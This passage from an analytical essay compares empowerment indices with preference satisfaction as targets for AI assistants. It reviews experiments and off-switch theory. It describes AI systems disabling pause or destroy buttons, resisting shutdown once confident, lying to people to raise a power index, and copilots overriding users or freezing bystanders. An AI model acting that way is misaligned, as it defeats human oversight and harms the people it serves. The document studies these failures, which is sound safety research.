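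They acknowledge in an appendix that the list can distort the index, because it may contain many more variations of some goals than of others. They suggest treating every possible state as a separate goal, so that designers don't have to draw up a list. This stops anyone from biasing the list directly, but the number of goals then depends on how much detail the world model contains. The two colours of car count separately again, and a model trained mostly on shopping data would probably distinguish more kinds of shoes than kinds of prayer.

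When an AI serves several people, describing one person's goals in more detail can change what it does, even if the detail is added evenly. Suppose designers split each of Ben's goals into two versions that are always as attainable as the original. This adds exactly 1 bit to his power in every situation, so it never changes what the AI would do for him alone. But aggregate power gives less weight to people who already have more power. With ξ (the parameter that protects the least powerful) at 1, the extra bit halves Ben's weight in any trade-off with Ann, even though he can do nothing new.

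The same problem affects the guarantee in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which assumes that every way of dividing a fixed reward among the states is equally likely. If the total reward is 1 and the model has one state for the train and one for the car, access to either is worth 1/2 on average. If the model divides the car into red and blue, access to the train is worth only 1/3 on average, but access to both cars is still worth 1/2, because Dina can pick whichever colour she values more. The AI doesn't use the assumption of equal likelihood when it acts, but the theorem's average depends on it, and anyone who compared assistants by that average would now favour the one that provides cars.

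Decision theorists know this problem from the Laplace Rule, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no evidence about which is more likely. Critics object that the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Gustafsson, in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that this objection would count against every plausible rule for deciding under ignorance, because they all depend on the division. If he is right, designers of an index can't remove this dependence with a better formula and have to defend the descriptions they use.

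### Whether thin assumptions are good enough

A defender of an index can accept all of this and argue that the alternative is worse. Preference learning also depends on how options are described, since a few paraphrases of one answer changed the winner under Borda count. An index at least uses the same fairly weak assumptions for everybody. The list of goals includes shopping and prayer without ranking their importance to Nora. If designers publish the list, her church can object that purchases take up four lines and prayer only one, and a correction would help every devout person the AI serves. An AI's guess about Nora's values is much harder for outsiders to check, and it may draw on things she would rather keep private.

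This defence works well for Rawls's list, which has five parts that anyone can read and dispute, but much less well for the AI measures. A set of goals extracted from a language model, or a world model with millions of states, could be thin without being public in any useful sense, because few people could find out how it treated them. Designers could publish both the index and what it recommends in a few hundred ordinary cases. Nora's church could then see that the AI kept choosing wages over free afternoons, even if nobody could trace the reason.

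A common list also repeats its mistakes. If it undercounts prayer, the same people lose in every decision. If an AI instead guesses each person's values separately, its errors may fall on different people, and each of them can correct it. Minorities with unusual ways of life are the most likely to have their goals described badly, and they may be the least able to get the list changed. Comparing the index with guesses also overstates its advantage where an AI can ask people what they want, as it can ask Nora whether she wants the afternoons.

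When asking everyone isn't practical, designers could extend Sen's intersection approach from weights to descriptions, so that the AI acts only where all reasonable descriptions give the same ranking. Both of Nora's lists rank a higher wage together with free afternoons above either one alone, so the AI could pursue the combination. The lists differ on which is better if she can have only one, so the AI should leave that choice to her. Each description the designers add reduces the number of cases the AI can settle, but leaving out descriptions that minorities would use makes more cases look settled than are.

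## Experiments with assistants trained to expand people's options

An AI could use a flawed measure of people's options and still help them, if the flaws rarely matter in the situations it faces. Since 2020, several research groups have tested this by training assistants to raise a person's empowerment, or how strongly her actions determine what happens next. In most of these tests the assistant doesn't know what the person wants, but the researchers do and can check whether she gets it more often.

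### Early tests in small games

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) starts with a simulated person trapped on a grid by heavy blocks. She tries to walk straight to a goal, and an assistant that can't see the goal can move the blocks. The paper compares an assistant that raised her empowerment with assistants that tried to infer her goal from her movements. These are the results for 100 random goals when four blocks surrounded her in the middle of the grid.

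| Assistant | Reaches her goal | Average steps when she succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses between two possible goals, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Chooses between two possible goals, neither correct | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant guessed wrong and put a block on the square she wanted. She then waited beside the block, so her behaviour gave the assistant no further clues. The empowerment assistant avoided this mistake, but she took almost twice as long as with an assistant that had the right goal on a short list. (A real person would probably have asked the assistant to move the block.)

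Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A copilot program could override the player's controls. The researchers rewarded two copilots for landing at the site, without showing them where it was, and gave one of them a bonus for empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so they based the bonus on how far apart the craft ended up in ten random simulated flights. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot that received the bonus and 17% with the other.

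Players also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. On average, they rated their control higher with it (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. So the evidence that players landed more often is much stronger than the evidence that they felt more in control.

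If the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which could prevent landing. This is a small version of the worry that an AI devoted to Ben's control would never let him spend his savings. Du and colleagues avoided the problem by trying bonuses of different sizes with simulated pilots and keeping the one that produced the most landings. They could do this only because they knew players wanted to land.

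*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) used simpler measures of a partner's choice, such as the number of states the partner could reach within a few steps. In one grid, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open for its partner. In another, the partner wanted an apple in a dead end. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because a dead end has few places to go, but one that looked further ahead left it open.

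Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried Du's method on both grids, looking 1, 3 or 12 steps ahead. Only the 3-step version opened the door, but it also blocked the dead end, so no setting worked on both grids. The designers could see which setting was best because they knew where the apple was.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested helpers in two more complex games. In one, two players had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one trained directly on its partner's reward. In the other, a game of tag, three helpers protected their partner better than helpers trained with a penalty whenever the partner was caught. They suggest that the choice measure worked better because it gave feedback at every step.

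In both games, they measured choice by how unpredictable the partner's next move was. That worked because the partner had few good moves when it was waiting for help or running from a pursuer. But someone who knows where she is going is also predictable. On this measure, Dina would have almost no choice while walking to her bus to work, and an AI could raise her score by making her hesitate.

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* treats these results as early tests of an altruistic AI and calls scaling them up "an obvious route forward". Myers and colleagues took a step toward this in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* by training neural networks to estimate effective empowerment. One network predicts later states from the current situation and the person's action, and another predicts them from the situation alone. If including the action greatly improves the prediction,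 the action mattered, and the assistant gets a higher reward. This method avoids simulating large numbers of possible futures.

With two blocks on a grid, the new method learned more slowly than Du's but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, it did better than Du's, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues also tested the new method in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human play stood in for the person, and its average scores with each assistant were as follows.

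| Kitchen | New method | Infers the cook's reward | Du's method | Acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. Its lead over the assistant that inferred rewards is less informative, because that assistant was no better than random in one kitchen and much worse in another. These results are therefore only weak evidence against learning people's preferences.

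In one example, the new assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to it, even though a second pot was nearly full. This made the cook's choice of pot matter more. A cook who mainly wanted to serve soup quickly might have preferred the assistant to fill the second pot.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers often use AI assistants that suggest code as they type. A long suggestion can be mostly right but contain a wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to write only the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

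1. Take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of each token (a short piece of text) that actually came next, given everything before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time, and keep the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

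The threshold is 2^−η, where η is a number the developers choose. Suppose the next seven tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. After four tokens the combined probability is 0.83, and after the fifth it falls to 0.33. If η is 0.32, the threshold is about 0.80, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer. If η is 4, the threshold is 0.0625, and it learns to write six.

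Predictable actions contribute little to empowerment, because an action can't provide more information about the future than it contains. If everybody would type the same thing next, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence over how the program turns out. The assistant can therefore type it for her and save her effort for the choices that matter.

But this reasoning gives only an upper limit on the programmer's influence. The name of a variable can be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, so the assistant may stop at trivial decisions. It may also stop where there is no decision to make, because 23 tokens that are each 99% certain have a combined probability below 0.80. The method never estimates what the programmer will be able to do afterwards. In practice, it trains an assistant to continue while it is confident, so the evidence that this empowers people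 has to come from the results.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant with a simulated programmer, a larger language model that accepted or rejected each suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. They used 554 problems from programming competitions and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. The table compares the new assistant with one fine-tuned to write the programmer's next 20 tokens, and with the best alternative in their results.

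| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Stops at decisions | Writes 20 tokens | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

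The paper's abstract reports that the method raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the figures in the table support a smaller claim. The gains over the 20-token assistant range from 31% to 191% and average about 107%. The gains over the best alternative range from 10% to 151%. Most of these are still substantial, though the smallest could easily be due to chance. The results don't include a simulated programmer working alone, so they don't show how much any of the assistants helped compared with no assistant.

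Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on solutions to 4,138 competition problems, written by the same language model that would play the programmer. Because the assistants learned from that model's habits, they may predict it much more easily than they would a person. The fine-tuned alternatives had the same advantage, so the comparison with them is fair.

The researchers also ran a study in which 18 people each worked on one of two short Python problems. Participants worked alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One was the new assistant, and the other was the same model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens at a time.

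| | New assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

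Seventy-eight percent of people preferred the new assistant, which made 38% fewer suggestions and had a 31% higher acceptance rate. The reported p-value of 0.015 for the preference matches a one-sided test, which checks only whether people favoured the new assistant. A two-sided test would give 0.031, which is still reasonably good evidence for such a small study. The difference in relevance was not statistically significant.

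The reason people preferred the new assistant is less clear. It differed from the other in its training and in the length and number of its suggestions, and people may just have liked being interrupted less. The study didn't include a fine-tuned assistant that made equally short suggestions. The deletions are also ambiguous, because if accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted a larger share of the text they accepted from the new assistant (about 22%) than from the other (16%).

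The version that people used also had η = 4, compared with 0.32 in the simulation. In the seven-token example, it would have continued through two tokens to which the language model assigned a probability of at most 50%. The study therefore tested a much weaker version of the idea that an assistant should stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

### User preference as the yardstick

Ellis and colleagues trained their assistant without asking people what they preferred, but judged it partly by what people preferred. They also chose the value of η for the main study because pilot participants tended to prefer it. If most of the 18 participants had disliked the assistant, the researchers would presumably have counted that against the method, even if the assistant had left people with more control.

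A defender of empowerment can reply that preferences can be evidence of empowerment without being the target, just as a doctor can ask whether a patient feels better without believing that health is the same as feeling better. Somebody who has just used two assistants probably has some idea which one got in her way. This reply is good, but it would be stronger if the questionnaire had asked about control. It asked which assistant people would enjoy more, which made more relevant suggestions and which one's work they had to delete more often. Users' ratings were also a poor indicator of disempowerment in the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed.

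The simulation shows that the less helpful assistant can have the higher acceptance rate, even when everybody agrees on the goal. When Llama 3.3 played the programmer, it accepted 54% to 60% of the suggestions from untrained assistants limited to ten tokens and only 32% to 49% of those from the new assistants, but it solved more problems with the new ones. Ellis and colleagues recognise this and also score assistants by a measure that gives credit only for correct programs and reduces that credit for every token the programmer has to read or write.

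The human study shows that the two targets roughly agreed on which assistant was better for these tasks, provided that the new assistant did give people more control. It gives no reason to choose one target over the other when they disagree. To find one, researchers would need a case where people enjoy handing over their decisions, and a measure of control that doesn't depend on enjoyment. For example, they could ask participants to change the finished program in a way they choose, or to solve a similar problem without help. The study also didn't include an assistant trained on people's past decisions to accept or reject suggestions, which is the most obvious preference-based alternative.

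Ellis and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used empowerment to evaluate language models. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner estimated the effective empowerment of models carrying out tasks on websites and found that it was highly correlated with their performance. But this measures the AI's control, and a benchmark of support for human agency would have to measure the user's. An AI that did everything itself could score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

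### What happens to a bystander

Yang and colleagues tested how an assistant affects a bystander, using five-by-five grids with boxes that could block people's way. The simulated user and bystander each planned a path to a goal and got a new goal when they arrived. The researchers trained some assistants to raise the user's effective empowerment over three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

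| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range of 27% to 96% covers both kinds of assistant. Assistants trained on empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, and the 96% comes from an assistant that pursued the user's goal. The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows, where the assistants were most capable.

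Yang and colleagues think the assistant that pursued the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze him to stop them. The empowerment assistant assumed the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's options, so it had already allowed for his movements and had less reason to stop them. This is a point in favour of empowerment as a target for an assistant with one user, but it may depend on the assumption of random movement. A more accurate model of the bystander could give the assistant a reason to freeze him.

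The rates of 43% to 61% are not strong evidence of a general tendency to disempower people, because Yang and colleagues count any loss of empowerment, however small. If an assistant had no systematic effect on bystanders, chance alone could leave them slightly worse off in about half of the layouts. Also, a random assistant that can freeze the bystander will presumably do so sometimes, which makes the comparison in the last row more lenient.

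The individual cases are more convincing because they show how the harm happens. In one layout, an empowerment assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the game. In another, it arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third, the bystander started trapped in a corner. The assistant could have freed him by moving one box, but it left him there because the user's goals never appeared in that corner. A rule against obstructing people would prohibit the assistant's behavior in the first two cases but probably not in the third, where it only failed to help.

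Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which people had to pick up a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that considered only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96%). This rate is far higher than in the earlier layouts, so it depends heavily on which situations the researchers choose. Maximising the sum instead gave the bystander more empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

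Overall, the bystander reached his goals more often with this assistant, and the user reached hers less often. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight and acknowledge that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. Adding the two people's power together is only one way to combine it. An assistant that followed Heitzig and Potham's index would sometimes take more power from the user than it gave a less powerful bystander, and the user would then have a reason to buy a different assistant.

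With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them could do. In a grid world, the researchers can supply a list of everyone's possible actions, but a manager's scheduling assistant would have to work out which of her colleagues might need a room next week and what they would do if they couldn't get one.

### What small tasks and simulated people leave out

A small test is better at revealing a failure than at ruling one out. The experiment with the blocked dead end proves that an AI can maximise a person's choices while keeping her from the one thing she wants. The experiment in which the helper stayed out of the way proves much less, because its designers had found the right setting for that particular grid.

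Simulated people also respond to assistants in very limited ways. Yang and colleagues' bystander keeps trying to reach his goal no matter how often the assistant blocks him. A real colleague might complain to the manager, which would reduce the harm, or give up on booking rooms, which would make the harm worse and harder to detect. A language model playing a programmer can't lose its programming skills when an assistant does the easy parts, and it has no way of life that the assistant could change.

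The measures were also easier to apply on a grid than they would be in a city. Yang and colleagues calculated empowerment from a person's position on the grid, so they had no red and blue cars to count separately, and they looked three steps ahead. An assistant for Ben would have to decide whether a month with his father is a loss of savings or a good use of them, and the consequences could take years to appear.

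The experiments by Du and by Ellis together involved only 38 people in their main studies, and within each experiment everybody had the same kind of goal, with players trying to land the craft and programmers trying to pass the tests. The researchers therefore could not test whether an assistant that expands options favours some ways of life over others. To do that, they would have to recruit people who want different things from the same assistant, such as a programmer who needs working code by Friday and a student who wants to learn to write it herself, and follow them for months.

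## What an AI would do if it maximised each target

An AI much more capable than the assistants in these experiments could find the outcome that scores highest on its target, even if its designers never imagined that outcome. The basic worry about all-purpose means is that an AI maximising them might leave people with plenty of money, health and skills but little chance to use them for anything they care about.

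### Means without ends

*Research Notes* proposed five all-purpose means as targets for humanity, and some commenters objected. One replied that civilisation has final goals of its own, and that reducing them to a list of means changes them. If an AI then optimised the list, the commenter argued, the outcome would look bad by the original goals. The commenter called this "Goodhart's curse", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that measures tend to become unreliable once people use them as targets.

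The author asked how giving an AI these targets could change people's final goals, and could not think of an obvious case where the list would go wrong if developers implemented it perfectly. People would keep their goals, but they might have to compete with the AI for the money and time needed to pursue them. Even a perfect implementation would be a problem if the list itself were wrong.

Another commenter objected that "self-improvement", one of the five, sounds uncontroversial only because readers take it to mean different things, from spiritual growth to altering the human body. On one reading, an AI might help extreme eugenicists gain power. The author agreed that somebody would have to define the terms, but thought the list was still a useful first step.

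A comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* imagines an AI putting a person in front of a box that encrypts whatever she types and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every keystroke would change the future, so her empowerment would be enormous, but she couldn't use it to bring about anything she wanted. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power would correctly rate her power as low, because she would have almost no chance of attaining any particular goal. The measure works less well for people who want to use up their options.

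### How far ahead the AI looks

Cannell's commenters doubted that an AI maximising Ben's control would ever let him spend his savings. Whether it would depends largely on how far ahead it plans.

Suppose an AI uses Heitzig and Potham's index to help only Ben. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that ξ, η and ρ are 1, that there is no discounting, and that each goal is either certain or out of reach. For each month of a plan, the AI divides 1 by the number of goals within Ben's reach. It then adds up the results and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

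Ben's savings put 20 goals within his reach. A month with his father would add 5 while it lasted, but it would use up the savings and leave him with 10 for the next two years. A training course would leave him with 10 goals for 25 months and 40 after that.

| Plan | Goals in month 1 | Months 2–25 | Later | Total over 1 month | Over 25 months | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the savings | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 6.00 |
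| Month with his father | 25 | 10 | 20 | 0.04 | 2.44 | 7.19 |
| Training course | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 4.88 |

An AI that looks one month ahead sends Ben on the trip to his father. One that looks 25 months ahead keeps his money in the bank, and one that looks ten years ahead enrols him on the course. Ben's preferences don't affect any of these decisions. The AI chooses the trip only if it ignores everything after the first month, and the course only if it looks more than six years ahead, so no single horizon would lead it to support both.

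Cannell suggests that designers could match the AI's discount rate to the person's own, but warns that discounting too heavily breaks the link between control and people's other goals. A commenter added that any fixed cutoff would cause odd behaviour near it, and that a flexible one would be hard to build. Cannell also expects people to become more patient as they live longer and predict the future better. That may be true, but it wouldn't help Ben now, while his father is ill.

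A longer horizon solves some problems. Cannell argues that the copilot in *Lunar Lander* hovered instead of landing because the game is short. If the craft had limited fuel and its pilot had years of life ahead, he argues, an AI that looked far enough ahead would land. He is probably right, but a longer horizon would also make an AI more reluctant to let Ben spend his savings.

### Children, climbing and refusing treatment

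Some choices remove options permanently. Once Ana has a child, for example, she can no longer attain goals that require not being a parent. Cannell concedes that an AI devoted to a narrowly defined group of people might try to end reproduction, but he thinks this becomes less likely as the group widens to humanity in general.

Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to hesitate before an irreversible step but eventually to obey. If it never obeyed, Ana could not attain the goal of having a child, so her power would be lower from the start. This reasoning works best if the AI commits in advance to obeying. An AI that decided again each month might always find that waiting another month kept her choice open longer. But Ana can't wait forever to have a child, so an AI that didn't account for her age would eventually make the choice for her by delaying.

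A long horizon makes the AI more cautious about dangerous sports. Suppose Ben can attain 64 goals each year, a season of climbing would add 4, and a bad fall would leave him with 8 a year for the rest of his life. By the same rule as before, applied to years, an AI that looks one year past the season will arrange the climbing if the risk of a bad fall is below about 1 in 120. If it looks 30 years past the season, the risk has to be below about 1 in 3,600. These thresholds are the same whether Ben lives for climbing or is going only because his friends asked him.

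Refusing treatment is an even harder case. The commenter JenniferRM asked how such an AI would react if someone decided to end their life after 500 good years. Cannell answered that an AI devoted to that person's empowerment would never want them to give up, while one serving all of humanity might allow it. He also argued that any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide, because suffering causes it and most people would rather end the suffering than die. Another commenter pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries.

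Cannell's argument is strong where somebody can relieve the suffering. It doesn't fit a dying patient who refuses more chemotherapy because she wants to spend her last weeks at home. If treatment would give her more time and more options, an AI that maximised those would press her to accept it. An AI that followed her preferences would respect her refusal, but it might also respect a refusal based on a misunderstanding. JenniferRM suggested that an AI should offer to empower people but never do it without their permission, which would give consent priority over the number of options.

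### Menus, confirmations and commitments

Heitzig and Potham work out how their AI would behave in several toy situations, most of them with a single person. One is the choice of how many options to offer. The person wants exactly one of the k options on a menu and sometimes picks wrongly. Her chance of picking the right one is

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how reliable she is. When β is 3, she is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular alternative. More options mean more goals she could attain, but a lower chance of attaining each one. Her power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1), which comes to 19 when β is 3 and ζ is 2.

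| Options on the menu | Chance she picks the one she wants | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |

This is an improvement on maximising channel capacity, which would lead an AI to keep adding options forever. But on the "best" menu, she gets something she didn't want almost half the time. Making her more reliable hardly helps, because the AI then lengthens the menu until her chance of getting what she wants is again about a half. An error rate that high may be fine for choosing a film, but not a medicine. Raising ζ to 10 would shorten the menu to two options.

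The AI will also ask people to confirm their orders. In the example, a person wants one of two things done and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each step of delay makes success count for 1% less. If the AI obeys at once, her capability to attain her goal is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, this rises to 0.96, because the AI would do the wrong thing only if she made the same mistake twice. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, so the AI asks once. If each step of delay made success count for 10% less instead of 1%, the AI would obey immediately.

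Heitzig and Potham also prove that their AI would make binding commitments if it could, at least when it serves one perfectly rational person. It would commit to what it was going to do anyway, because she can plan better when she knows how it will behave. For example, Dina can accept more invitations if the AI that runs her taxis has guaranteed to pick her up whenever she asks. But if the AI has misjudged her situation, a binding commitment prevents it from correcting the mistake.

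### Side effects that Heitzig and Potham concede

The AI might gain more power than the people it helps. Even if it shares all its scientific findings, some may be useful only to the AI because nobody else understands them. It might also redistribute power between people or mislead them about each other.

Suppose 40 residents would each pay for an evening bus if they expected at least 30 others to pay. Each of them expects only 10 others to pay, so nobody does. An AI could raise the index by falsely telling everyone that 35 neighbours had already signed up. They would all pay, and Dina would be able to go out in the evenings.

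Heitzig and Potham reply that these effects occur only when they increase aggregate human power, so they aren't clearly undesirable. This will persuade only people who already accept the index as the right standard. Heitzig and Potham also suggest penalising the AI when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own model, which would discourage the lie about the bus. But this treats accurate beliefs as worth having even when they reduce people's power, and the index alone doesn't support that.

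### Pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham's AI will usually let people pause it but not destroy it. The possible goals in their example include having the AI paused and having it running, so a working pause button adds 1 bit to a person's power. A destroy button adds another bit, but using it ends the AI's help permanently, whereas a pause only interrupts it.

In a numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it, and the AI discounts future power by 1% per step. The AI leaves the pause button working if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11. It disables the destroy button unless people are very unlikely to press it.

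But the figure of 1 in 11 doesn't follow from the index. When ξ and η are 1, the index's penalty for low power halves with every extra bit, but the calculation in the paper's appendix makes it inversely proportional to the number of bits. The index's formula gives these limits instead.

| Bits of power the person loses while the AI is paused | Highest chance of a pause per step that the AI accepts |
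|---|---|
| 1 | Any |
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

An AI whose help was worth 10 bits would therefore disable its pause button if it expected people to pause it in more than about one step in a thousand. An AI would still disable its destroy button unless the chance of destruction was below about 0.2% per step, even if its help were worth only 1 bit and nobody ever paused it.

The more people rely on the AI, the less it will let them stop it, which is the opposite of what safety requires. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might break down or become corrupted, so that it avoids making people dependent on it. If that worked, people would lose less during a pause, and the AI would have less reason to prevent one.

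### Why uncertainty about preferences can help

An AI that tries to satisfy preferences can have a different reason to let people switch it off, because it can learn from their decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an AI whose goal is to do what is best for a person but which is uncertain what that is. The AI can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

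Suppose an AI plans to accept the time offer for Ben. The plan is worth either 10 or −8 to him, and switching the AI off is worth 0. The table shows each approach's expected value to Ben.

| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Acts immediately | Lets Ben decide, if he is never wrong | Lets Ben decide, if he is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8 | 7.0 |
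| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If Ben is never wrong, he stops the plan only when it would hurt him, so letting him decide can't be worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general, and also prove that letting him decide is better as long as the AI thinks the plan could be either good or bad. But if Ben is wrong 10% of the time, the AI does better by ignoring him once it is more than about 88% confident that the plan is good. An AI that was certain would accept the off switch only if Ben were perfectly rational.

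Sometimes the AI should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

The argument also requires the AI to treat Ben's decision as evidence about what is good for him. If it treats his button presses as random, it never has a reason to prefer waiting for him. In Heitzig and Potham's two-button example, people press the buttons with fixed probabilities whatever the AI is doing, so a pause gives the AI no reason to think it has made a mistake.

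### Why the reason may fade

An assistance game is designed to reduce the AI's uncertainty about what people want, but as the AI becomes more certain, it has less reason to accept being switched off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people make mistakes, an AI will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. Losing this reason may do little harm if the AI has learned the right preferences, but it can also become confident in the wrong ones. The assistant in the earlier example became 98% confident that Ben valued free time highly after watching him choose the time offer twice, and it would have been just as confident if he had misread the contract. Suppose he had, and that he then reads it properly and presses the switch. If the AI assumes that he is wrong 10% of the time, it will still be 84% confident that the plan is good for him.

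Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that uncertainty may not help if it is about the wrong things. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for this kind of assistance game.) In his example, there is a 10% chance that programmers have put a sign error in the AI's reward function. The faulty AI is still uncertain about what people want, but every possibility it considers favours going ahead, so it does so even when ordered to shut down. In half of the cases with the error, going ahead loses 50 points. This lowers the average result by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points people can gain at best.

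Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order. People can now get an average of 0.9 points, but the heavy losses return if the AI can avoid the situations where the order works.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out another condition, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already recognised. If the AI can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needs, and decide alone. An AI that has read years of Ben's messages might not need his decision to work out what he wants.

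Designers could try to keep the AI uncertain about more things. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that an AI given extra features to consider errs towards obedience but still achieves more for its owner than one that always obeys. But *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that too much uncertainty can make an AI underperform. Carey doubts that anyone could build an AI that is uncertain about everything that might matter.

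### When the AI's model of people is wrong

An AI that is wrong about what somebody wants will usually do less damage if it maximises an index of their options than if it maximises their preferences. Suppose an AI with a fixed budget for Dina's transport is confident that she only wants to go to work. If it maximises her preferences, it may spend the whole budget on making that journey faster. If it maximises her options instead, it will open routes to several places, so she will have a good chance of reaching the clinic when she needs it.

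This advantage largely disappears if the AI is wrong about what people can do. An AI that thinks Dina's β is 3 will give her a menu of 19 options. If her β is 1, she will pick the one she wants only 13% of the time, compared with 73% on the two-option menu that would suit her. An AI that underestimates people will be paternalistic. It will offer them too few options, and it may disable its pause button because it expects them to press it too often.

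People are also less able to correct an AI that follows the index. If Dina tells an AI that maximises preferences that she doesn't want to go to work, she gives it evidence that its plans are wrong, and it should change them unless it is overconfident. An AI that follows the index has no reason to act on the same complaint unless it reveals something about her options, because the index counts what she could attain. Cannell thinks AI systems needn't accept correction if empowering people is already the right goal. But nobody can be sure of that in advance, and Carey points out that a shutdown button is for cases where every other assurance has failed.

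Neither target guarantees that people will be able to stop the AI. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that an agent will reliably prevent people from pressing its off switch if it expects a better result when nobody presses it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive. An AI that is confident it is satisfying Ben's preferences would expect a better result if nobody switched it off, and so would one that is confident it is expanding his options.

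When a personal assistant doesn't know its user well and she can easily switch it off, the main danger is probably that it mistakes what she wants, so the index of options fails more safely. For a powerful AI that millions of people depend on, the ability to stop it matters more. The index gives the AI a stronger reason to resist being stopped as people come to rely on it, whereas continued uncertainty about their preferences would give it some reason to let them intervene. Since that uncertainty may not last, Carey wants AI systems to obey shutdown commands even if much of their design is wrong, for example by relying on one small module that engineers have verified.

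## Targets that combine or replace the two

Designers could use an index of all-purpose means for some of an AI's decisions and aggregated preferences for others, or combine the two in one formula. They could also drop both targets and hold the AI to standards of conduct instead.

### A guaranteed minimum, with preferences above it

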